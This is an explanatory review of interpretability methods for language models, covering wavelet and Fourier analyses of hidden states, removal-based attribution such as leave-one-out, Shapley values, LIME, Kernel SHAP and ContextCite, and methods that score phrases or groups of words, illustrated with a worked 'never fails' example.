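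Two controls support a link with metaphor. Ten pairs of literal sentences that differed in complexity showed no effect, with an average difference of −0.0005. Two metaphors with the same meaning, "She is a lightning bolt" and "She is a speeding bullet", each differed from "She is very fast" but not from each other. This pattern held across ten such triples.

The position of the effect is less certain. When the researchers applied the direction from their 25 pairs to the real texts, the effect appeared at positions 0 to 4. When they recalculated the direction from the real texts, it appeared at positions 5 to 10, which they take as confirmation because it falls inside the original range of 5 to 13. But positions 0 to 4 and 5 to 10 don't overlap, even though the two directions were almost the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.964 (1 would mean identical).

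The small number of layers also limits what wavelets can show here. The models have 12 to 36 layers, so each signal has only 13 to 37 values, far fewer than the pixels in one row of a photograph. In GPT-2 Small, the 13 scale values at each position all come from the same 12 updates. At the largest scale, the wavelet's bell-shaped envelope has a standard deviation of 13 layers, which is longer than the whole path. Most of that wavelet therefore lies over the constant values that the researchers added beyond both ends.

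*LLM Hallucination Detection* (2025) also treats the layers as time steps and uses a Fourier transform of the hidden vectors to detect hallucinations, a model's false or invented statements. Such a detector can work even if the frequencies only correlate with the errors and don't cause them.

### Across the embedding dimensions

The order of an embedding's dimensions is arbitrary, so dimension 1 is no closer to dimension 2 than to dimension 700. Some researchers have nevertheless applied frequency transforms along the dimensions. According to *Discrete Cosine Transform as Universal Sentence Encoder* (2021), Kayal and Tsatsaronis used the cosine transform in 2019 to shrink word embeddings. *Efficient Sentence Embedding using Discrete Cosine Transform* (2019) applied it along the sentence, separately for each dimension, and kept the lowest-frequency coefficients as a summary of the sentence.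 This second approach gave better results, according to the 2021 paper. Kiruluta (2025), in *Wavelet Logic Machines*, reshapes token embeddings into three-dimensional blocks and applies wavelets along every axis. His classifier scored 89.3% on the SST-2 film reviews, against 90.1% for a small transformer. He calls the wavelet coefficients "explicitly interpretable", which is doubtful wherever an axis follows the order of the embedding dimensions.

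That order is arbitrary in a precise sense. Let $h$ be a token's vector, written as a row, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders its entries. Let $W$ be any weight matrix that multiplies $h$, and let $u$ be an update that a layer adds to it. Then

$$(hP)(P^\top W) = hW, \qquad hP + uP = (h + u)P$$

If we reorder the rows of $W$ to match the vector, the product stays the same. If we also reorder the columns of the matrices that produce the update $u$, its entries match the vector's new order and the two still add correctly. Layer normalisation uses the mean and spread of the entries, which don't depend on order, and we can reorder its learned weights too. If we also reorder the entries of each embedding and the rows of the final output matrix, the model has exactly the same attention weights and logits for every text.

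*On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves this property for a full block of a common transformer design. *GradMetaNet* (2025) explains that every layer's vectors need the same reordering because the network adds each layer's update to the vector that layer received.

Reordering a vector's entries and their output weights together changes the vector's spectrum but not the logit. For example, the vector (1, 1, −1, −1) with output weights (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3) gives a logit of 0.3. Swapping the middle two entries of both gives (1, −1, 1, −1) and (0.5, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3), and the logit is still 0.3. In the first vector, the Haar half-differences within the pairs are 0 and all the variation is coarse. In the second, they are both 1 and all the variation is fine. Whether the vector counts as "low-frequency" therefore depends on the arbitrary order in which its entries are stored.

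A model's dimensions can be transformed in ways other than reordering without changing its function. For models with RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation, *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) also allows sign flips. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) uses orthogonal transformations, such as rotations, which mix the dimensions.

Transforms along the sentence don't have this problem, because reordering the dimensions only changes how the signals are numbered. A filter that treats all dimensions alike gives each signal the same result as before.

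### Along the number line

Numbers have a natural order, but a Fourier peak along that order isn't necessarily a usable feature, as the LSTM's number embeddings showed. *Convergent Evolution* also explains why.

When numbers are grouped by their remainder after division by $T$, the total power at period $T$ and its overtones measures how far apart the groups' average embeddings are. If that power is zero, the averages are identical, and the linear classifier that the researchers used as a probe can do no better than chance. A peak is therefore necessary for the probe to succeed, but it is not sufficient, because the averages don't capture the spread within each group.

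Suppose the embeddings have one dimension and we want to separate even from odd numbers. If 0, 1, 2 and 3 have the embeddings 0, 1, 0.1 and 1.1, a cut at 0.5 separates them. If the embeddings are 0, 1, 2 and 3, the even and odd numbers alternate, so no single cut works. The averages of the two groups differ by 1 in both cases, so the peak at period 2 is equally high.

The researchers found peaks even without a model, in a count of how often each number occurs in the training text. They also trained a transformer on text in which they had replaced every number with a random one, drawn according to those overall frequencies. Its embeddings kept the peaks, but the probe's score fell to chance. With a transformer trained on the original text, the probe scored 85 for remainders after division by 10, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

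A successful probe is better evidence of a usable feature than a peak is. It still doesn't show that the model uses the feature.

### Testing whether a frequency causes an output

*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024) goes further by changing the model's computation as it runs. The researchers treated the possible answers to an addition problem as a number line and filtered frequencies out of individual modules' contributions. Without filtering, the model answered 99.74% of the test problems correctly. Removing low frequencies from the attention modules or high frequencies from the feed-forward modules did not reduce accuracy, but removing high frequencies from attention or low frequencies from the feed-forward modules did. The researchers conclude that the feed-forward modules use low frequencies to approximate the size of the answer, while attention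 uses high frequencies to work out remainders. This is causal evidence about how the model performs one task, addition, which has an unusually regular structure.

A comparable test on a sentence would filter the vectors at one layer, leave all the later layers as they are and measure the change in the original output. Let $H$ be the vectors of all the tokens at that layer, $H_B$ their component in band $B$, and $S$ the logit that the remaining layers compute. The effect of the band is

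$$\Delta_B = S(H) - S(H - H_B)$$

This test involves no newly trained classifier, so a change in $S$ shows that the network itself is sensitive to the removal. However, it could be sensitive only because the filtered vectors are unlike anything it normally processes. A tester should therefore also remove random components of the same size, and replace $H_B$ with the same band from another sentence, such as "Her acting often fails to impress". In a next-token model, the filter must use only the current and earlier tokens.

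Chakrabarti and colleagues propose suppressing individual scales of the paths through the layers to learn whether the model needs those scales to process metaphors. They have not yet run that experiment.

Even a clear result would identify only a frequency band at a particular layer, where every vector already mixes information from several words. Someone would still have to change the words to find out whether "never" or "fails" was responsible.

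## What can be learned by removing words and fitting a simple model?

The simplest way to find out whether a word affected a model's output is to remove it and run the model again. Unlike gradient methods, this requires no access to the model's weights or embeddings. But the explanation can change depending on what counts as "removing" a word and how the new outputs are turned into one score per word.

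### Four ways to remove a word

A removal operator is the rule for taking a token out of the input. The simplest is deletion. Deleting "never" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting fails to impress", a normal sentence with the opposite meaning. Deleting "fails" leaves "Her acting never to impress", which hardly anyone would write. Both deletions show what the model outputs when the word was never there. Deletion also moves every later token one position earlier, which can affect the output by itself. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) avoids this shift by blocking attention to the removed token in every layer while the other tokens keep their positions. However, the remaining words are just as ungrammatical as they are after deletion.

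Replacing a word with a mask token keeps its place but hides which word it was. The score then measures how much that particular word mattered, given that some word stood there. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) recommends masking for text and claims that it avoids the out-of-distribution signals that zero or average baselines can introduce. This claim is reasonable for BERT when one or two words are masked, as in its training. It is more doubtful when masks cover most of a sentence, or for GPT-style models, which need some other placeholder that may never have been used this way in their training data.

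Sampled replacement swaps the original word for another. The Mindful Modeler blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* gives the example of replacing "Palm Beach" with other place names. The sentence stays plausible, but the score now compares Palm Beach with other places instead of with no place at all. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent, a method that replaces each token in turn with alternatives that fit the context. The result depends on which alternatives it draws. Replacing "never" with "rarely" would probably change the output little and make "never" look unimportant, while replacing it with "often" would reverse the review's meaning. Random words from the vocabulary would mostly produce nonsense, and even words that fit individually can clash when several change at once.

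The fourth operator, infilling, uses a language model to fill all the gaps together. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 20 variants of each text. The model must keep the unmasked words unchanged. It is instructed to preserve the classifier's original label in half the variants and to push the text towards a different label in the other half.

The infilled texts read well, but the instructions influence the scores. If the infiller replaces a neutral word with a strongly negative one, the classifier's output changes and the neutral word appears important. The method is also more likely to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words, so its results partly reflect that initial assumption. Fluent text can still be unfamiliar, since the infiller may have to write around an awkward set of fixed words.

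Mihaila and colleagues tested the method on 150 texts with BERT classifiers, checking whether words that human annotators had marked got higher scores than unmarked words. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For SST-2 film reviews, their method scored 0.681 and integrated gradients 0.665. Their reported improvements imply scores of about 0.51 for LIME, a popular deletion method described below, and 0.25 for LIME on ungrammatical sentences. A score that far below chance may reflect a systematic mismatch, such as a reversed sign, rather than noisy explanations. Agreement with annotators measures plausibility, and the test used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so the results don't show that fluent variants make explanations more faithful.

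The problem of unfamiliar text gets worse when a method removes many words at once. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2025) gives the example of a short restaurant review with 15 distinct words, which becomes "their menu! garlic amazing! greek" after eight of them are removed at random. A classifier trained on whole reviews will still output a probability for this text, but that probability may be poor evidence of how it handled the original. Faithfulness tests that erase words have the same problem. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* warns that results depend on the erasure operator, so scores are comparable only if they come from the same one.

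### Two answers for "never fails"

The scoring rule matters even when everyone agrees on the operator. Suppose a sentiment model gives the scores below, where positive numbers mean a favourable review and the other four words always stay.

| "never" | "fails" | Text after deletion | Invented score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Her acting never fails to impress | +2 |
| Kept | Removed | Her acting never to impress | −1 |
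| Removed | Kept | Her acting fails to impress | −2 |
| Removed | Removed | Her acting to impress | +1 |

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time from the full text. Let $N$ be the set of removable words, and let $v(S)$ be the model's score when only the words in $S$ remain. The score for word $i$ is

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This gives $2 - (-2) = 4$ for "never" and $2 - (-1) = 3$ for "fails", so both words appear to push strongly towards a positive verdict. The two differences add up to 7, but removing both words lowers the score by only 1.

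Shapley values, which the game theorist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a payoff among players, also take into account what a word does when other words are missing. We start with neither word, add them one at a time in every possible order, and average the changes:

| Order | Change from "never" | Change from "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| "never", then "fails" | −1 − 1 = −2 | 2 − (−1) = 3 |
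| "fails", then "never" | 2 − (−2) = 4 | −2 − 1 = −3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 1 | 0 |

Leave-one-out uses only the changes that occur when a word comes last, which are 4 for "never" and 3 for "fails". If we want to know how much removing "never" would change the output for this sentence, 4 is the right answer. Shapley values instead divide the total change of 1 between the two words. A score of 0 for "fails" could easily mislead a reader, because the word raises the output by three points when "never" is present and lowers it by three when "never" is absent, and the two effects cancel.

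Leave-one-out can miss important words when they duplicate each other. Suppose a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for a score of 1. Removing only one leaves the score unchanged, so leave-one-out gives both words 0, while the Shapley value of each is 0.5.

### Computing Shapley values

For $n$ words, the Shapley value of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

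The bracket is the change from adding word $i$ to the words in $S$. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orders in which exactly the words in $S$ come before $i$.

Shapley values are the only scores that meet four conditions:

- Efficiency: the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the full text and the text with every removable word gone.
- Symmetry: two words that always cause the same change get the same score.
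- Null player: a word that never changes the output gets 0.
- Linearity: if a model's output is the sum of two other models' outputs, each word's score is the sum of its scores for those two models.

A word with a score of 0 need not be a null player, as the example of "fails" shows. The conditions also don't determine which removal operator to use, so two programs can both satisfy them and still give different scores for the same sentence.

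An exact calculation needs the output for all $2^n$ subsets of the $n$ words, which takes 64 model runs for six words and more than a million for 20. A program can instead draw random orders, add the words one by one in each order, and average the change in output from each word. Each order takes $n + 1$ runs. In the example, a single order gives "never" a value of either −2 or 4, while its true value is 1. After $m$ random orders, the typical error is $3/\sqrt{m}$, so reducing it to 0.3 takes about 100 orders.

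The formula also requires a given subset to always have the same value. Chatbots usually sample their words at random, so the same input can produce different outputs. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) prove in *llmSHAP* that the scores need not add up to the right total if the program reruns the model each time a subset comes up. The calculation adds the subset's value in one place and subtracts it in another, and these values don't cancel if the outputs differ. Storing the first output and reusing it makes the scores add up correctly, but each stored value is still a random draw, so another run can give different scores.

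Naudot and colleagues also describe a faster variant that computes Shapley values within a sliding window of a few neighbouring words, always keeps the words outside the window, and averages the scores where windows overlap. A window of one word gives leave-one-out, and a window as long as the text gives the full Shapley value. Windows of intermediate length lose both efficiency and symmetry, which the paper shows with a counterexample of four words, a window of two and a total of 2 to divide. The scores printed in the paper add up to 1.25, but the algorithm as written gives 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 3.25. The paper's conclusion is correct with either set of scores.

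### LIME for text

The best-known method that fits a surrogate model to variants of one input is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, describe how its standard implementation works on a text with $d$ distinct words:

1. It draws a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, with equal chances, and deletes $s$ randomly chosen words. If a word occurs ten times, all ten occurrences go. It repeats this to make 5,000 variants by default.
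2. It records each variant as a mask $z$, a list with 1 for each word that is still there and 0 for each word that is gone.
3. It runs the model on every variant and stores the probability $y$ of the class that needs explaining.
4. It gives each variant a weight $\pi$ that is larger the closer the variant is to the original.
5. It fits a linear model to the masks and probabilities. The coefficients are the words' scores. LIME often keeps only the words that matter most for the fit, so that the explanation stays short.

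The weight depends only on the share of words deleted:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth $\nu$ sets how quickly the weight falls, and its default is 0.25. A variant that has lost a tenth of its words then has a weight of 0.98. The weight is 0.50 if half the words are gone and 0.02 if nine tenths are. The fit minimises

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \beta_j^2$$

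where $\beta_j$ is the score of word $j$. The last term discourages large coefficients, but with 5,000 variants and a few dozen words it has little effect.

We can fit such a surrogate to the four invented scores. With equal weights and no penalty, the best additive model is

$$\hat v = -0.5 + 1 \cdot z_{\text{never}} + 0 \cdot z_{\text{fails}}$$

The surrogate predicts 0.5 for both texts with "never" and −0.5 for both texts without it. The actual scores average 0 and their squares add up to 10, while the squares of the predictions add up to 1. The surrogate therefore explains 10% of the variance, and no other additive model explains more. The remaining 90% comes from the interaction between the two words. A Fourier transform over the masks has a term for this interaction, but an additive model does not.

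LIME's weights change the coefficients. If "never" and "fails" are the only removable words and we query each version once, the default weights are 1 for the full text, 0.50 for each text missing one word and 0.0003 for the text missing both. The last text has almost no effect on the fit, which matches the other three and gives coefficients of 4.0 and 3.0, the same as the leave-one-out scores. The fit also predicts about −5 for "Her acting to impress", which the model scored +1. The same method can therefore give scores of 1 and 0 or scores of 4 and 3, depending only on how fast the weights fall as words are removed.

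### Kernel SHAP

Kernel SHAP fits the same kind of linear model but chooses the weights so that the coefficients become Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee proposed it in 2017. *Investigating Linguistic Steering* (2026), which uses it to score 100 adjectives in prompts, gives the weight for a mask that keeps $k$ of $n$ features:

$$\pi(k) = \frac{n - 1}{\binom{n}{k}\, k\, (n - k)}$$

For six words, the weight is 0.167 when one word is present or one is missing, 0.042 when two are present or two are missing, and 0.028 when three are present. Texts with almost no words therefore get as much weight as texts with almost all of them, whereas LIME gives texts with almost no words very little weight. When $k$ is 0 or $n$, the denominator is zero and the weight is infinite, so the surrogate has to match the model's output on both the full text and the text with all removable words gone.

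In the example, this fixes the constant at 1 and makes the two coefficients add up to 1. The best fit under these constraints has coefficients of 1 for "never" and 0 for "fails", which are the Shapley values. It predicts +2 for the text with only "never" and +1 for the text with only "fails", but the model gave −1 and −2. The surrogate therefore gets the sign wrong for both texts, even though the scores add up to the total.

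Equal weights gave the same two coefficients only because there were just two words. Suppose a model outputs 1 when three particular words are all present and 0 otherwise. The Shapley values are 1/3 each, so they add up to 1. A fit with equal weights gives each word 1/4, because a word changes the output in only one of the four combinations of the other two.

With all $2^n$ masks, Kernel SHAP gives exact Shapley values. In practice it uses a sample of masks, and the results vary with the sample. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) reports that scores from runs that differ only in random seed can correlate weakly unless the number of samples is large. The ranking from a single run may therefore be partly noise. Running Kernel SHAP again with another seed is an easy check, although it doubles the computation.

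### What LIME recovers from simple models

Mardaoui and Garreau asked whether LIME gives sensible scores when the right answer is obvious. They studied models whose input is a list of word frequencies, with rarer words counting more (TF-IDF), and left out the step in LIME that shortens the explanation.

Mardaoui and Garreau prove that with enough variants the scores settle around fixed values. The number of variants their proof requires grows with $d^9 e^{10/\nu^2}$. At the default bandwidth, the exponential alone is about $10^{69}$, so no real run has enough variants for the guarantee to apply. They acknowledge that the bound can require an unreasonable number of variants. In their experiments, 5,000 variants gave scores close to the predicted values, which suggests that the bound is much higher than necessary.

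The fixed values are mostly reassuring. If a model outputs 1 whenever a certain word is present, LIME gives that word 1 and every other word 0. When the model is linear and the bandwidth is wide, a word's score is about 1.36 times the product of its coefficient and its TF-IDF value. If a small decision tree outputs 1 when a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything", those three words get high scores and the others get scores near zero.

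Their formulas also show what LIME can miss. Integrated gradients could not distinguish a model that outputs 1 only when both "never" and "fails" are present from a model that adds 0.5 for each word. LIME can't either when the text is long and the bandwidth is wide, because it gives each word about 0.5 in both models. Its variants include texts with only one of the two words, on which the models differ, but the linear fit averages out the difference. Checking how well the surrogate predicts the model's outputs would expose the problem, and LIME users could report the result alongside the scores.

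The bandwidth is a more serious practical weakness. Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. More samples don't help, because each score is correct for its bandwidth.

Many researchers have tried to make LIME more stable. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Mihaila et al., 2025) reviews its variants and sorts them by what they change and which problem they address. Some group the samples in a fixed way, use statistical tests to decide how many to draw, or choose the bandwidth automatically. These changes can make repeated runs agree. But most of the variants still delete words at random, so the runs may be agreeing on how the model treats broken text.

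### Fitting outputs and describing the computation

Even a surrogate model that predicts every output perfectly shows only which words the output depends on, not how the language model computes it, because networks can reach the same outputs by different steps.

Lopardo and colleagues found a case in which LIME's scores correspond to identifiable parts of the computation. They analysed a transformer with a single attention layer, in which a placeholder takes the position of each removed token. For a long text and a wide bandwidth, the score of word $j$ is approximately

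$$\beta_j \approx \frac{3}{2} \sum_{t\,:\,\text{token } t \text{ is word } j} w \cdot \big(\alpha_t v_t - \alpha_{h,t} v_{h,t}\big)$$

Here $\alpha_t$ is the attention weight of token $t$, $v_t$ is the vector that attention averages, and $w$ turns the result into the model's output. The quantities with $h$ are the same ones for the placeholder in that position. LIME's score is thus roughly the token's contribution minus what the placeholder would have contributed. The token's contribution gets its sign from $v_t$, which attention weights alone leave out. The score also depends on the removal operator, since a different placeholder would change the subtracted term.

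In an experiment on a text with 99 distinct tokens, the formula closely matched five runs of LIME. But the model lacks the further layers, skip connections and nonlinear steps after attention that real language models have. Lopardo and colleagues used this small model to compare seven ways of scoring the words of one sentence, including gradients, LIME and attention. The methods gave different results, and the researchers don't recommend any of them over the others.

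A surrogate is even further from the model it explains when it is fitted to another model's outputs. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) explains text from a large closed model by giving the same text to a smaller open model, removing parts of the prompt, and measuring how the smaller model's probabilities change. This avoids repeated calls to the expensive larger model. The scores describe how the smaller model uses the prompt to predict the larger model's words, so they help explain the larger model only if both models use the prompt in similar ways.

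### ContextCite and sparse regression over sentences

Additive surrogates should work better when the parts of the input act separately. Whole sentences in a document often do, especially if only a few of them are relevant to a question. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses this to find which sentences in a set of documents led a language model to a particular statement.

ContextCite is meant to find the sentences that caused a model to make a statement, which the paper distinguishes from sentences that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and gives a wrong answer, nothing in the documents supports the answer, but the misread sentence still caused it.

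The method keeps the model's response $R$ fixed and measures how probable the response remains as sentences disappear. Let $z$ be a mask over the $d$ sentences and $p(z)$ the probability of $R$ given the question and the remaining sentences. ContextCite draws masks uniformly, so that each sentence is missing about half the time, and converts the probabilities to logits:

$$g(z) = \log \frac{p(z)}{1 - p(z)}$$

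Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, which makes them awkward for a linear model. On the logit scale, the steps from 0.5 to 0.9 and from 0.9 to 0.988 are equal. ContextCite then fits a linear model by LASSO, a regression that minimises

$$\sum_i \Big(g(z_i) - b - \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

The penalty on absolute values sets many of the weights $w_j$ to exactly zero, and the remaining weights are the scores.

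LASSO can save many model runs when few sentences matter. In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a document of 98 sentences, and ContextCite used only 32 masks. An ordinary regression with 98 unknown weights and 32 observations has infinitely many solutions that fit perfectly, but LASSO can still find a good one if most weights are near zero. Here, two sentences were mainly responsible for the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects. For the two words in "never fails", the effect of removing both is not close to that sum.

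Deleting whole sentences also leaves text that is closer to ordinary writing than deleting individual words does. In an example from Mihaila and colleagues, deleting words from "The movie was bad" leaves "movie bad". Deleting a sentence can still break references, for instance when it named the person whom a later sentence calls "She".

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on summaries of news articles and two kinds of question answering, using up to 1,000 examples from each dataset. They measured how much the response's probability fell when they removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effects of new random masks. With only 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and leave-one-out. Average attention came close to it for Llama-3-8B but did poorly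 for Phi-3-mini, so a user can't assume attention will work for a new model.

Both tests remove sentences, as ContextCite does, so they favour it over methods such as attention that don't use removals. But the tests measure what ContextCite is meant to predict. They also show that additive effects are common enough in these tasks for a linear surrogate to be useful, even on a dataset whose questions require combining information from several documents.

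Removing words and fitting a simple model can help detect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a document that a model will read. ContextCite ranked the hidden instruction as the most influential part of the input in more than 95% of cases. This success is easier to understand than most, because a successful attack must strongly affect the output, and removing it must undo that effect.

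### Costs and results with recent models

The number of model runs determines which of these methods are practical. For a document of 98 sentences, leave-one-out needs 99 runs, LIME uses 5,000 by default, and exact Shapley values would take about $3 \times 10^{29}$. Mindful Modeler estimates that approximate Shapley values take a couple of hundred runs or more for a single predicted token.

Closed models also make this harder because they may not provide token probabilities. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude provide none, and some other models provide them only for the most likely tokens. A user can still record whether the model's answer changes, but this loses most of the detail. If removing a word lowers the probability of "Positive" from 95% to 55%, the most likely answer is still "Positive", so the word scores zero.

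*MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed to attribute answers in search systems that write from several sources. A language model splits the answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point, and the method computes Shapley values from those ratings without generating the answer again. In the paper's own comparison on MuSiQUE, a collection of questions that require several steps, Kernel SHAP used at least 15 times as many tokens for similar quality. On MS MARCO, a less curated collection, it used four times as many. Part of the saving arises because the ratings describe which sources support the answer, whereas removing sources tests which of them led the model to it. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) instead uses a small surrogate of 181 million parameters for generated sentences.

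Liaw and colleagues estimate all the leave-one-out scores together. They let the attention to each part of the prompt fall gradually from full strength to zero, then approximate the model's output by a polynomial in these strengths. One gradient gives the linear terms for every part, and they estimate the higher terms from random combinations of parts. The method relies on stability, which roughly means that the higher terms shrink quickly. If stability holds, the number of runs depends on the desired accuracy but not on the prompt's length. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

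Liaw and colleagues have so far tried the new method on one prompt, with Llama-3.2-1B. The prompt had 12 short passages, one of which said that a ceramic coating turns blue when heated. They directly measured the effect of removing that passage and used the new method only for the 11 irrelevant ones. The estimated terms shrank as stability requires, but this was an easy case. They call the experiment a proof of concept and note that ordinary leave-one-out may be faster with so few passages. The method also needs gradients, so it can't be used on closed models.

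*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) contains one of the broader recent tests of LIME and Kernel SHAP on language models. It mainly studies how removing attention layers affects explanations, but it also reports results for the intact models. Because of the computing cost, it uses 200 texts from each of eight collections and averages over three random seeds. The table shows comprehensiveness / sufficiency for LIME on three collections, which are yes/no questions (BoolQ), film reviews (SST-2) and tweets (TweetEval). Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better.

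| Intact model | BoolQ | SST-2 | TweetEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0.384 / 0.127 | 0.105 / 0.097 | 0.016 / 0.166 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.344 / 0.145 | 0.110 / 0.126 | 0.214 / 0.464 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 0.476 / 0.248 | 0.391 / 0.350 | 0.180 / 0.155 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 0.603 / 0.211 | 0.354 / 0.367 | 0.228 / 0.230 |

On BoolQ, LIME clearly finds tokens that matter, since removing its top-ranked tokens lowers the models' confidence much more than keeping only those tokens does. On film reviews, the two drops are nearly equal for every model, so both the top-ranked tokens and the rest matter. For Llama-3 on tweets, removing the top-ranked tokens makes almost no difference. Differences between models are harder to interpret, because a model that starts out more confident has more confidence to lose.

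The results for the altered models give reason not to read too much into any single score. When Tropeano and colleagues removed one attention layer from Llama-3, its accuracy on BoolQ fell only from 82.1% to 82.0%, but LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.384 to 0.088. With four layers removed, comprehensiveness was back up to 0.342. The model with one missing layer may depend on its input in a more diffuse way, or it may react differently to broken text, and these scores aren't enough to determine which.

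## How can groups of words be explained?

An additive surrogate explains only 10% of the variance in the invented scores for "never" and "fails", because most of the effect comes from the two words together. To measure this interaction, we can compare the effect of "never" when "fails" is present with its effect when "fails" is absent:

$$\Delta = \big[v(\text{both}) - v(\text{fails})\big] - \big[v(\text{never}) - v(\text{neither})\big] = [2 - (-2)] - [-1 - 1] = 6$$

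If the two words acted separately, $\Delta$ would be 0.

Four model runs are enough to test one pair of words, but a text of 1,000 words has 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion groups of five. To narrow the search, some researchers consider only the phrases in a tree that runs from single words up to the whole text. Others apply a Fourier transform to the model's outputs under different masks and look for the few groups with large coefficients. Both approaches describe a prediction using units larger than one word, as wavelet scales do for images.

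### Phrases from a parser

*LS-Tree* (Chen and Jordan, 2019) gets its phrases from a constituency parser, a program that divides a sentence into a tree of nested grammatical phrases. The language model then scores each phrase with all the other words blanked out, which takes one run per phrase. If every phrase splits in two, the tree for a six-word sentence has 11 nodes, including the single words, so the model runs 11 times instead of once for each of the 64 possible ways to blank out words.

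Each word gets a score $\psi_i$, chosen so that the words' scores add up as closely as possible to the effect of every phrase in the tree $\mathcal{T}$:

$$\min_\psi \sum_{S \in \mathcal{T}} \Big[ v(S) - v(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in S} \psi_i \Big]^2$$

Suppose the tree has a node joining "never" and "fails", and the other four words stay in place. Adding only "never" to the text without either word changes the score by −2, adding only "fails" changes it by −3, and adding both changes it by +1. The best fit gives "never" a score of 0 and "fails" a score of −1, and it misses each of the three changes by 2.

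Chen and Jordan measure the interaction at a node by how much the fit changes when they include that node. They adapted this from Cook's distance, which measures how far a regression's coefficients move when one data point is removed. In the example, the fit without the joint node gives scores of −2 and −3, and including the node raises each by 2, so the signed interaction is 4. For a phrase inside a larger phrase, they leave the larger one out of both fits because it contains the same words.

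If the tree contained every group of words, the fitted scores would be Banzhaf values, which average a word's effect equally over all subsets of the other words. Chen and Jordan prove that their scores extend Banzhaf values by treating every group outside the tree as additive. This assumption is a problem for the example sentence because a standard parse groups "fails to impress" before attaching "never", so "never fails" is not a phrase in the tree. The interaction between "never" and "fails" would show up at the larger phrase "never fails to impress", and a reader couldn't tell which of its words was responsible.

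Chen and Jordan compared these word scores with the weights of a linear model that only counts words. On SST film reviews, the average correlation was 0.591 for a convolutional network, 0.580 for an LSTM and 0.465 for BERT. They conclude that BERT is the least linear of the three, but the correlations alone don't establish this, because a perfectly additive model with different word weights would also correlate poorly. One of their examples gives more direct evidence. In a review that calls a film "funny but perilously slight", BERT's strongest interaction was at the node that joins "funny" to the rest of the phrase.

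A dependency tree links each word to the word it modifies or completes, so it would connect "never" directly to "fails". SyntaxShap (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) uses such trees in a version of Shapley values for models that predict the next token. It averages over subsets of words that fit the tree, rather than over all subsets. This takes grammar into account, but the method still gives one score per word, so it doesn't show the joint effect of a phrase. SyntaxShap and LS-Tree both assume that the parser is right and that the model combines words in a similar way to the parse.

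### Phrases from the model's outputs

In 2020, Hanjie Chen, Guangtao Zheng and Yangfeng Ji proposed building the tree from the model's behaviour instead. Their method starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits a phrase where its two sides interact most weakly. It measures that interaction with a Shapley-style average of differences like $\Delta$, using only nearby phrases to reduce the number of model runs. Because "never" and "fails" interact strongly, the method should separate them late.

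Zhang and colleagues (2021) built their interaction trees in the opposite direction, starting with single words and merging neighbours that interact strongly. Neither approach needs a parser, so the trees can reveal groupings that a linguist wouldn't expect.

Both methods only form phrases from adjacent words. If the review said "Her acting never, in a career of forty years, fails to impress", the smallest phrase containing both "never" and "fails" would have eight words. Both methods are also greedy, meaning they take the best-looking step each time and can't undo it. An early cut between two words that matter together keeps them apart at every lower level.

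### Paragraphs, sentences and words

A long document already has a hierarchy of paragraphs, sentences and words. In 1977, the mathematician Guillermo Owen extended Shapley values to players who belong to groups. For Owen values, we again add words in random order and average the changes in the output, but we must add all the words in one group, such as a sentence, before starting on the next.

Suppose one sentence of a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", another contains "brilliant", and any one of these words is enough to give the review a score of 1. Each word's Shapley value is 1/3. With Owen values, each sentence comes first in half of the orderings, so "brilliant" gets 1/2 while "superb" and "wonderful" get 1/4 each. The total is the same, but a word's score now depends on what else is in its sentence. Owen values therefore assume that the review's sentences are sensible units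 for the model too.

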